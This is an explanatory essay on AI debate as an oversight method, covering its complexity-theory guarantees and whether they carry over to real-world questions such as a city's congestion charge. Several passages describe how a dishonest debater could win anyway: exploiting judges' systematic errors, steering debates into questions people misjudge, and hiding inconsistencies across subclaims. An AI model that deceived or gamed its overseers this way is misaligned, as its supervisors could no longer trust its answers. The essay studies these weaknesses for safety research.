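# Whether the proven guarantees of AI debate extend to questions about real-world consequences

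## What AI debate is and what its first theorem promised

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for their supervisors to answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, usually a person or a program that stands in for one, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and supported it with a theorem from computational complexity, the field that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

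The theorem is about questions that a computation could settle in principle, such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game. But much of what people would like to ask a powerful AI system is what will happen in the world if somebody takes a given action. It is far from obvious that the theorem applies to these consequence questions.

Irving and colleagues started from the limits of human feedback. People can show an AI system how to do some tasks, and they can recognise good performance on others that they cannot do themselves, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, even a fully explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to spot. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong and need criticising in turn. In debate, the two systems keep criticising each other's claims until the remaining disagreement is simple enough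 for a person to judge.

### The rules of the game

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. The system trains by self-play, as the strongest Go programs do, debating copies of itself and learning from its wins and losses. After training, it can answer questions without a debate.

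The 2018 paper illustrates the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A debater who abandons a losing answer and switches to another, such as Hawaii, has admitted defeat. The debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, so the judge never sees everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. But because each side picks its strongest reply at every turn, that one path is evidence about the whole tree.

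All of this rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical matter, and their own test of it was small. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and a judge program saw only the few pixels they revealed. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time from six pixels revealed in a debate. For that result, the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. The honest side won only 74.4% of games without that commitment.

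Later tests with language had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of one AI model debate statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer brought no improvement. Weaker AI models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some got worse. In both experiments the researchers, unlike a city weighing a new policy, knew the right answer before the debate began.

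Although the theorem does not mention questions about consequences, the 2018 proposal considers them and covers actions as well. For a system that acts step by step, such as one that operates a robot, Irving and colleagues suggest one debate per action, since each choice depends on what happened after the last. They also expect that if one debater proposes something with bad consequences, the other will be able to warn the judge.

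### What the theorem states

To prove a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Complexity theorists count such programs as fast. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

A judge who hears from only one system, with no opponent, can settle the questions in a class called NP, where every "yes" has a proof that a fast program can check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups, but if a system provides 300 names, the judge only has to look up 44,850 pairs. If the system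 answers that no such group exists, it has no list to provide, and nobody knows a general way to write a short proof of that answer.

An opponent helps. Suppose the question is which group of mutual friends is the largest. Alice names a group, and Bob wins if he can name a larger one. Against a perfect opponent Alice has to name the largest group straight away, and the judge only counts names and looks up friendships. Write q for the question and H for the judge's program, which outputs 1 when it accepts Alice's case. Alice wins if there is a statement x such that H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes:

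∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for all". If the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches a class called PSPACE, which contains every question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory. The computer can reuse that memory, so it may run for exponentially many steps. Examples of PSPACE problems are playing Go perfectly with a turn limit and simulating physics for an exponential number of steps, as long as the description of each state stays small.

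The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The proof uses the textbook result that every PSPACE question amounts to asking whether the first player can force a win in some game of this kind, refereed by a fast program. The debaters play that game and the judge applies its rules.

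Every NP question is also a PSPACE question, and complexity theorists expect PSPACE to be much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it. An algebraic relative of P ≠ NP was recently proved, but as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

Theorists split a guarantee like this one into completeness, which means that the honest side wins when the claim is true, and soundness, which means that a dishonest side cannot win when the claim is false. In the 2018 theorem, both hold with certainty, given best play. Other versions allow some probability of error, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) expresses the guarantee in terms of payoffs. The debater who argues for the claim receives a payoff equal to the probability that the judge accepts it, and the opponent receives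 one minus that probability. If the protocol works, the side with the correct answer can always secure the larger expected payoff, so training a system to win should also train it to be right.

A judge can settle a debate by reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read. Suppose the answer in dispute comes from a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate, and her values for its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The paper also proves that for every problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of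 the question's length.

Irving and colleagues caution that the complexity arguments are "analogies only". They note that the theory assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that has limited computing power but never makes a mistake.

### Halving an eight-step computation

A judge can rule on an exponentially long computation after a short debate because the debate repeatedly halves the part of the computation in dispute. A small example shows the whole method.

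A calculation starts with 5 and repeats the same step eight times. Each step multiplies the number by three, adds one, and keeps the last two digits. The correct sequence is 5, 16, 49, 48, 45, 36, 9, 28, 85. Alice claims that the final number is 58, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge has time to check only one step. In each round, Alice must state the number in the middle of the disputed stretch, and Bob must pick the half he rejects.

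| Round | Stretch in dispute | Alice's middle number | Half that Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 1 to 8, from 5 to 58 | 45 after step 4 | Steps 5 to 8, from 45 to 58 |
| 2 | Steps 5 to 8, from 45 to 58 | 6 after step 6 | Steps 5 and 6, from 45 to 6 |
| 3 | Steps 5 and 6, from 45 to 6 | 35 after step 5 | Step 5, from 45 to 35 |

The judge now works out step 5. Three times 45 plus one is 136, which leaves 36, so Alice loses.

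Alice could choose where to put the error, but she could not get rid of it. Her 45 in the first round was true. Her 6 in the second round was false, but it was a good choice because 6 does lead to 19 and then to 58. If she had truthfully said 36 in the third round, the error would have been in step 6 instead. Some half of a false stretch must always be false, because if both halves were right the whole stretch would be right, and this gives soundness. If she had claimed 85 and stated true numbers throughout, every half would have been correct and she would have passed the final check whatever Bob picked, which gives completeness.

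Eight steps need three rounds because 2³ = 8. A million steps need 20 rounds and a billion need 30. The same approach works for counting how many prime numbers lie below some enormous x. Alice states the totals up to x and up to x/2, Bob picks the half where he thinks she is lying, and they repeat this until the judge has a single number to test. Bob has to know which half is wrong. In the theorem he can work this out because he has unlimited computing power, but real debaters can run into obfuscated arguments, where both sides know that there is an error and neither can find it.

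The example depended on the judge knowing the rule for a single step and on both sides accepting the same starting number. If the judge didn't know the rule, the last round would leave Alice and Bob disagreeing about one step, and the judge couldn't tell who was right. (Later theorems let the judge consult an oracle, a source that answers any permitted query in one step.) Alice and Bob could also both compute correctly and still reach different answers if they hadn't agreed on the starting number. Engineers who use halving to settle disputes about computations on blockchains build these conditions into their designs. In *opML* (2024), a design for running machine learning on a blockchain, the parties run the same program and agree on the initial state before the search begins. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes an earlier protocol by Canetti and colleagues in which the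 referee narrows the dispute to one step and then runs that step itself.

### A city considers a congestion charge

Now suppose a city asks whether a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy times, would reduce serious road injuries over two years. Alice says yes, because fewer cars should mean fewer collisions. Bob says no, because the remaining cars will go faster and their collisions will be more severe.

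Both arguments have some merit. Tang and van Ommeren (2020), in *Accident Externality of Driving*, model accidents as rising with both the density of traffic and its speed. Removing cars lowers density, which reduces accidents, but raises speed, which increases them. The density effect probably dominates on quiet roads, while the speed effect could dominate on badly congested ones. They estimate that London's charge, which began in 2003 at £5 a day, cut traffic by 9.4% and accidents by 6.0%, but raised serious injuries and deaths by 6.5%.

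On those numbers, Bob would have been right about London. But Colin Green's research on the same charge favours Alice. LSE's *In addition to saved travel time the London congestion charge has saved lives* reports his finding that accidents causing death or serious injury fell by just under four a month.

New York began charging in January 2025, and its early results do not settle the matter either. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Congestion Relief Zone Results After Year One Suggest Notable Road Safety Benefits* reports that average monthly crashes in the zone fell from 549 in the year before the charge to 496 in the first six months after it, while crashes in a comparison zone fell from 502 to 492. The effect on crashes that injure or kill was less clear, and the researchers suggest that faster traffic may partly explain this.

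The halving procedure doesn't work on the city's question because there is no simulator of the city for the debaters to argue about. Alice can forecast the state of the streets after one year, Bob can pick the year he disputes, and they can keep narrowing the dispute to one afternoon at one junction. But the judge then needs a rule for calculating the traffic at four o'clock from the traffic at three o'clock, and nobody has one. Nobody has the starting state either, which would have to include where every driver and cyclist plans to go and how much of a hurry they are in.

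Chance adds to the difficulty. A second's delay at a crossing can determine whether a collision happens. Serious injuries might fall by luck for two years under a charge that made the streets more dangerous. Irving and colleagues note that halving a simulation works only when the simulation is deterministic, meaning that each state fixes the next.

Alice and Bob could wait two years, agree on every injury in the police records, and still disagree about what the charge had caused. Saying that a charge "reduces" injuries means comparing the city with the charge to the same city without it, and only one of those cities will exist. Tang and van Ommeren studied the same charge as Green but reached a different conclusion about whether serious harm went up or down.

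## The judge as a source of answers: doubly-efficient debate

The halving example worked because the judge knew the rule for a single step. But many steps in a real argument depend on judgement, such as whether a study of London's charge used a fair comparison, or whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous. A competent reader can answer such questions, but nobody knows how to write a program that would give the same answers.

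Debate theory therefore treats the reader as an oracle, so it need not explain how the reader reaches an answer. Formally, an oracle O is a function that takes a question written as a string of l bits and returns 0 or 1. A computation with access to O can write down a question z at any point and receive O(z) in the next step.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use the oracle mainly to represent human judgement, but they also let it include search results, readings from cameras and sensors, and the outputs of other software. This makes their theorems relevant to questions about the world, because a judge who cannot calculate the traffic on a bridge might still be able to look it up.

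The debaters and the judge can all query the oracle. In practice, a person answers the judge's queries, while an AI system answers the debaters' queries by predicting what a person would say. People's time is expensive, so the theory counts only the judge's queries as a cost of training. After training, people no longer answer queries, and users trust the first debater's output unless the second points out a flaw.

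### Why an oracle calls for a second debater

A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, who hold that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because the judge can question people but has no code for them.

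Without an oracle, debate would not need its second debater. A judge who can ask a single system random follow-up questions, rather than only check its written proof, can settle every question in PSPACE, the same class that debate can settle. Adi Shamir proved this in 1992, and the theorem is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs.

The proof turns logical formulas into polynomials. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Both give the right answer when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values for other numbers. A false claim about a formula then becomes a false claim about a polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the judge can almost always expose the false claim by checking it at a random number. But the judge then has to evaluate the formula at values such as x = 7, where an oracle has no answers.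 If a question is the string 0110, it makes no sense to ask what a person would answer if the second bit were 7.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proved that IP = PSPACE fails for almost all oracles. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the questions of length n. A program can do this with little memory by going through all the questions and remembering only whether the count of yes answers so far is odd or even.

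If n = 20, there are 1,048,576 possible questions. A judge who has time for 1,000 of them must have less than a 0.1% chance of asking some particular question. Changing the oracle's answer to that question alone makes an odd count even, so a claim that was true becomes false. But a dishonest prover can carry on as if nothing had changed, and the judge will notice only by asking that question. A judge who accepted the claim more than two thirds of the time when it was true will therefore accept it almost as often when it is false, while soundness requires the judge to accept a false claim less than one third of the time.

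Two debaters can settle the same question by repeatedly halving the set of questions. In each round, Alice states whether each half contains an odd or even number of yeses, and Bob picks a half she got wrong. After 20 rounds one question remains, and the judge puts it to the oracle. Neither the debaters nor the judge need to know how the oracle works. The 2018 theorem relativises for the same reason, since its judge only needs to ask the oracle ordinary questions.

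The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem also fails with an oracle. Without an oracle, one can rewrite the proof of any NP claim so that a judge can test it by reading three bits at random. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) describes an oracle, constructed by Lance Fortnow, for which some NP claims have no such proof, even if the judge may read far more than three bits.

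### Alice writes, Bob points and the judge checks

Under the 2018 theorem, the honest debater might need exponentially many steps of computation to play perfectly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wanted a debate that the honest side could win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited time. They call such a debate doubly efficient, because the judge also has little work to do.

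In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose a computation takes T steps and may consult the oracle at any of them. Alice claims the result is 1, and Bob disagrees. As in the debate about a circuit, Alice writes out the result of every step, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge redoes that step from the earlier entries it depends on, but can now consult the oracle if the step requires it. Alice wins if her entry is right, and otherwise Bob does.

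One of the paper's examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher supplies a plan: find the studies, exclude any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a question for the oracle. If Alice lies about the second study, part of her transcript might look like this:

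| Step | Task | Correct entry | Alice's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask whether study 1 has a clear flaw | No | No |
| 2 | Count the studies kept so far | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Ask whether study 2 has a clear flaw | No | Yes |
| 4 | Count the studies kept so far | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Ask whether study 3 has a clear flaw | No | No |
| 6 | Count the studies kept so far | 3 | 2 |

Three of Alice's entries differ from the correct ones, but Bob would lose if he pointed to step 4 or step 6, because both counts follow correctly from her earlier entries. He has to point to step 3, and the judge then asks a person whether study 2 has a clear flaw.

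If Alice's result is true, she can write the correct transcript and pass the check wherever Bob points. An honest Alice therefore always wins, which gives completeness. If her result is false, at least one entry does not follow from the earlier ones, because otherwise the whole transcript would be correct. Bob can find that entry by running the computation himself and looking for the first place where Alice's transcript differs from his. An honest Bob therefore always wins in this case, which gives soundness.

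Each debater runs the computation once, which takes on the order of T log T work. The log T factor comes from tracking a position among T steps, which takes about log₂ T bits. The judge needs time on the order of l log T and makes at most one oracle query. If the review grows from a thousand steps to a million, Bob's pointer grows from 10 bits to 20, and the judge still asks a person at most one question. That question may be long. If a person has to read an entire study to say whether it has a flaw, l is the length of the study.

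The halving procedure also works with an oracle, and the debaters do about the same amount of work. But the judge then has to check every intermediate state that Alice writes down, and each state includes the computation's entire memory at that moment. For a computation that uses S bits of memory, this takes the judge time on the order of S log T.

### Separate copies and proposed plans

The protocol with the full transcript is a type of debate with cross-examination, an idea Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020. In these debates the judge can read selected parts of the transcript, and every party can question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate with one another.

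Suppose Alice claims that she can colour an enormous map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. The map is too large for her to write out the whole colouring. If the judge asks her for the colour of one region and then of its neighbour, she can always choose a different colour for the second. But if two copies of Alice each hear only one of these questions, neither knows which colour to avoid. As long as the copies are identical, their answers define a single fixed colouring of the whole map. If no valid colouring exists, some pair of neighbours must match, and Bob can tell the judge which pair to ask about.

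Cross-examination is easy to arrange with a language model. The judge can run several copies, or question the same model after deleting the earlier messages. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

In the caffeine example the researcher supplied the plan. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also consider debates in which Alice supplies it. She begins by stating a witness w, which might be a solution or a plan together with an argument for it. A computation M then checks the witness with the help of the oracle, and the debate is about the transcript of that check. Alice is claiming that

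M^O(x, w) = 1

where x is the question. The researcher could then simply ask whether caffeine improves learning. Alice would write a plan, justify each part of it and carry it out, and Bob would point to a step that he thinks is wrong. The judge still needs only a constant number of oracle queries.

The paper calls these arguably the most important problems for safety, because they include cases where an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that it will have the desired outcome. That is very close to a consequence question. If the city asked Alice how to reduce serious injuries, her witness could be a congestion charge with a detailed argument for it, and the judge could test the argument by asking a person about one step.

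The theorem covers Alice's work once she has a good plan, but it does not guarantee that she can find one. If Bob defeats her plan, a better one might still exist. The judge tests whether people would accept every step of the argument, not whether the charge will reduce injuries. The argument must also be one that people could have checked in full, given enough time, and both debaters must predict people's answers very accurately. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough. Their second theorem covers oracles whose answers vary by chance, but it requires an extra condition on the computation.

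### How much the judge has to read

A judge who asks only one question still has to find the right place in the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound that covers every PSPACE question, and they also worked out exactly which questions a judge can settle within that bound. These are the questions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited amount of advice that depends only on the length of the question.

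The proof applies cross-examination to the judge. Alice and Bob first hold a complete debate. Alice then writes out every step the judge's program would take to decide who won, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Repeating this method on the new, simpler judge does not reduce the judge's work any further.

The judge must also read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on every bit of the question. Letting the judge choose at random what to read could reduce this by no more than about three bits. For a question of a million bits, the minimum is about 20, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give 20 as a round figure for the total the judge must read, however hard the computation. That is a little optimistic, because the bound for circuits applies to the judge's own program. A judge whose program had a trillion logic gates might have to read 43 bits, which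 is still very little.

These results do not yet cover a judge who consults people. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that there is no oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both gaps as open problems.

### Doing without an opponent

Debate requires two equally able systems, one of which argues for the right answer. Chen and colleagues point out that both conditions may fail in practice, and they look for ways a judge could check a single system with no opponent.

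Debate cannot reduce the judge's work for every computation. Barbara and colleagues proved that if the oracle's answers are random, some computations of t steps require the judge to make a number of queries proportional to t, so the judge might as well run the computation directly. Follow-up questions do not help, and the proof holds even if a dishonest prover has limited computing power. The odd-or-even count shows the difficulty, because changing a single answer reverses the outcome.

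Many computations are less fragile. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. To get a false result, Alice has to lie about more than that fraction of the answers, so the judge can catch her by checking some at random. If ε is 1%, 300 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a lie, however many answers the computation uses. In general, the number of checks the judge needs is proportional to 1/ε.

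New York's crash figures are robust in this sense. Average monthly crashes in the charging zone fell by almost 10%, and errors in 1% of the records could not reverse that fall. But if one year had 100 serious injuries and the next had 99, a couple of misfiled records could change the answer to whether injuries fell. Legal texts can be even more fragile. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

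Spot checks work only if Alice must commit to all her answers before she learns which ones the judge will check. Chen and colleagues enforce this with either checksums or cryptography. The cryptography requires less work from the judge, and a prover with limited computing power cannot break it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to enforce the commitment without cryptography. The judge saves a snapshot of the AI system, asks one question, restores the snapshot and asks the next, so no answer can depend on the other questions. This is similar to questioning separate copies, and it fails if the system can store information somewhere that the judge does not rewind.

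Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations that queried a digit-recognition program up to 67 million times. The same kind of program had judged the 2018 debates about handwritten digits. The new judge made a median of about 76 queries and had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. Making fewer queries saved time only when the original computation made more than about seven million.

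The oracle could also have a simple mathematical form. If its answers come from a low-degree polynomial, the judge can again use the fact that different polynomials rarely agree, and Chen and colleagues show that a single query at a random point is enough. Any database can in principle be extended to such a polynomial, but there is no known way to do this with a person.

The judge can also rely on signed answers. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, consider oracles such as a physician's judgement or a laboratory test. The physician or laboratory digitally signs each answer, so Alice can show it to the judge, who does not have to ask for it again. This works for every computation and needs no honest opponent, but the judge has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers.

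### Measuring the city as it is now

A city's traffic department could act as an oracle of this kind, since the definition includes sensor readings. In the theorems Alice and Bob have used here, an oracle answers at once, anyone can ask it again, and it gives everyone the same answers.

A bridge sensor's stored count of the cars that crossed between eight and nine last Tuesday has all three properties. Alice, Bob and the judge can each look it up quickly, as often as they like, and they will all find the same number.

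A new traffic count takes an hour. The judge can wait that long because it makes only one query, but the debaters may need an answer from the oracle at every step of a long computation. When the oracle is a person, the debaters predict that person's answers instead of asking. Here they would have to predict the traffic, and the guarantee depends on the honest side predicting it correctly.

It is also impossible to repeat the eight o'clock count at noon, because the traffic has changed. The answer to "How many cars are on the bridge?" depends on when it is asked, so Alice and Bob could both consult the sensor honestly and get different numbers. They can avoid this by specifying the time, as in "How many cars were on the bridge at 8.15 on Tuesday 3 March?" That question has one answer, but anyone who asks it later needs a record of the count, and there won't be one if the sensor was broken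 that morning.

Measurements of things that change slowly come closer to meeting the definition. Two surveyors who measure the width of a junction a week apart should get nearly the same result, and a third can check them if they don't. But two sensors on the same bridge may give slightly different counts, so Alice and Bob would need to agree in advance which one to use, just as they had to agree on the starting number before they could halve a calculation.

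## A conclusion the judge would endorse and a conclusion that is true

The theorems so far show that a judge who checks one step can reach the result that a person would reach by checking them all. The city wants a true answer about its streets. Getting from one to the other takes a further argument:

1. There is a procedure M that relies on human judgement. It is far too expensive to run in full, but if somebody did, it would give the right answer.
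2. Debate gives the answer that M would give.
3. Therefore debate gives the right answer.

The theorems prove only that debate matches M. Whether M would be right depends on how well people judge and what they are judging, and complexity theory cannot prove anything about that.

Researchers who work on debate treat it as an assumption that the conclusion a judge would endorse is true. The first assumption of the complexity models listed in Irving (2025), *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, is "If we ran M in full, we'd get a safe answer". Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might one day argue that a system trained by debate is safe. Their M produces every possible argument and counterargument, and people (or a program that simulates them) judge every path through the resulting tree. They want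 a mathematical proof that debate approximates M. They call the truth of M's answers a hypothesis, and can offer only weaker support for it, such as theoretical arguments and trial debates. They take this indirect route because nobody can check a system's answers to very hard questions against the truth, which is also the main reason debate is needed.

Even then, they claim only that M is right for most tasks. Their sketch is about an AI research assistant in an offline data centre, where a few wrong answers would do little harm. A city that asks a single question about its streets might get one of the wrong answers.

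### What a poll about caffeine studies settles

The review of caffeine research in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* shows how much a conclusion the judge would endorse can differ from a true one. When people's answers vary, Alice writes the probability that a person would say a study has a clear flaw, perhaps ¾, rather than that it has one. The debaters then draw the entry in the transcript at random with that probability. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree that the study is flawed is close enough to ¾; otherwise Bob wins.

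In the theorem's sense, an honest debater is therefore one who correctly predicts what the raters will say. Suppose the students in one trial could taste whether their drink contained caffeine, and those who tasted it worked harder because they expected it to help. Alice knows this ruins the result, but only one rater in ten would call it a clear flaw, even after she points it out. If she writes 10%, she is safe from any challenge. If she writes 100% because the flaw is there, Bob objects, nine raters in ten side with him, and she loses.

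A win for Alice shows that she carried out the plan as the raters would have judged it. This is useful because the researcher learns, without rereading everything, that Alice didn't quietly drop inconvenient studies or invent flaws in them.

The guarantee doesn't establish that caffeine improves learning. Scientists may never have published the trials that found no effect, and even a perfect search of the literature would miss those. If the raters overlook the same flaw in every trial, the statistical step combines a dozen results that all err in the same direction, and the estimate becomes more precise without becoming more accurate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in AI safety research. Ten papers might each give some evidence that a new AI system is safe, but if they all assume the same mistaken theory of how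 such systems behave, treating them as independent leads to far too much confidence in the overall conclusion.

If Alice had written the plan herself, Bob could also object that it ignored unpublished trials. But he would still win only if people agreed that ignoring them was a mistake.

### Arguing that a plan will work

Alice argues that her own plan "will have the desired outcome", in the words of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. Their theorem is about whether her argument passes M's check, while the city cares about whether the plan would reduce serious injuries. Assuming that M is right means assuming that a plan has an argument that passes the check if and only if the plan would work.

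The 2023 paper describes its results as covering problems whose solutions people could verify by "extremely extensive human reflection". In the caffeine review, people reflect on trials that have already taken place, but with a new plan they must judge forecasts before anyone has acted, and they may accept a bad forecast or reject a good one.

A judge may reject a plan that would work. Buhl and colleagues note that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. A system that had studied thousands of junctions might recognise a dangerous one without being able to give a convincing step-by-step argument.

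*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post that explains the 2023 paper, replies that human judgement and whatever the AI system does are both computations, so on a common assumption about computers, people could reproduce the system's reasoning with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps. The post concedes that even a polynomial increase may be too much. If the number of steps grows with the cube, a thousand steps for the AI system become a billion for people. Even someone who could take enough steps to reproduce all of the system's reasoning would know that it had calculated its forecast in the way it claimed, but would still need a reason to believe the forecast.

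People may also accept a plan that would fail. The check requires only that one argument pass, so a single persuasive bad argument is enough. If people would approve one bad argument in a thousand, a system that can draft a million of them will have about a thousand to choose from. M's judges would also hear every counterargument, which should expose many of the bad arguments, but a counterargument helps only if the judges can see that it is right.

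Splitting up an argument can also hide an error. Buhl and colleagues worry that a debater could define the same term differently in different subclaims. Alice might count a serious injury as any hospital admission in one part of her case and as any injury the police recorded as serious in another. If each judge sees only one part, each may correctly approve it even though the parts are inconsistent. Cross-examining separate copies of Alice about what she means by the term can catch this.

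Training makes these weaknesses more serious, because a system that learns to win will learn to exploit whatever its judges fail to notice. Bowkis and colleagues expect the surviving errors to be mostly those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Irving compared this with training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program soon learns moves that work only against that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one.

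### Errors that more judges do not remove

Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, which helps only when each person is right more often than not. If each rater is right 60% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time. But if a common misconception means that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and adding more raters will make it worse.

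For this reason, Buhl and colleagues worry about systematic errors but expect random ones to average out during training. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, similarly writes that debate depends critically on a correct and unbiased human judge.

Expert judges can be systematically wrong too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves needed to travel through. Suppose Alice and Bob had debated its existence in 1880 before a panel of leading physicists. A perfect debate would have produced the conclusion the panel would reach after hearing every argument, probably that the aether exists. Physicists stopped believing in it only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Some argument available in 1880 could perhaps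 have led the panel to Einstein's theory, but only if the panel had found that argument convincing.

Breaking a question into smaller ones may not get rid of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing protocols assume one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. Some of the small questions will still be hard, and experts will disagree about them. In the city's debate, one such question might be how far London's experience applies to a city with fewer buses. Splitting the question is still useful if people judge the parts better than they would judge the whole. Bowkis and colleagues say nobody yet knows how often that is true for the kind of safety research they discuss.

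Most training debates would use a program that imitates human judges, so a judgement may be wrong because people are mistaken about the world or because the program imitates them inaccurately. Buhl and colleagues would need evidence that both kinds of error are small, and it is unclear how small they would need to be. They suggest comparing human judgements with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but warn that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument, even though their sketch leaves out questions involving value judgements and covers only AI research, where they expect fewer biases. Questions about congestion charges are unlikely to be easier, since many of the people judging them would have to pay the charges.

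Researchers have proposed several ways to improve the judges. Buhl and colleagues suggest better tools, more careful selection of judges, and a rule that lets debaters block the kinds of claims people tend to misjudge. *Can we trust the judge* proposes building known cognitive biases into the debaters' training, and using signal detection theory to model human judgement. That theory has separate measures for how well judges tell flawed arguments from sound ones and how readily they say yes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends testing the human side of such methods in experiments where people play the AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues think better judging alone is unlikely to be enough.

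### Letting Bob overrule the judge

The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can still work when the oracle gives wrong answers to some questions. The errors might affect any set of questions of limited size, or a randomly chosen set.

Robust computations already tolerate a few such errors. Irving looks for a protocol that would help when the original procedure is more fragile. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. He measures this fraction using a distribution μ that specifies how likely each question is to come up.

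Under this rule, Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the judge asks one of them, Bob may replace the answer with any other. If people's errors fit within ε, Bob can choose exactly the questions they get wrong and supply the correct answers, so Alice cannot win with a false claim by exploiting their mistakes. But Bob can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that would survive errors in any fraction ε of the answers.

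Bob cannot write out his whole set, because there are too many possible questions. Irving instead saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and asks Cliff about each question as it comes up. The judge restores the snapshot after every question, as in Guan and colleagues' method. The judge also tests Cliff on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't overrule people too often. Irving acknowledges that Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

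Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, doubted in a comment on Irving's post that many claims would survive the rule. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program eventually stops, with an oracle that can determine this for any program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so Bob could overturn all of the relevant ones. Alice would struggle to win unless she could prove her claim without the oracle. Similarly, questions about caffeine trials are a tiny fraction of all the questions people have to judge, so if ε were 1% of that total, Bob could overturn every answer about caffeine.

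Much therefore depends on the choice of μ. Irving describes two possibilities, the questions people normally receive and the questions trained debaters end up asking them. Even if people are wrong about only 1% of normal questions, debaters could steer almost every debate into that 1%. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the debaters' questions, which they can observe directly, but they must then assume that people are nearly always right about those questions too, however strange.

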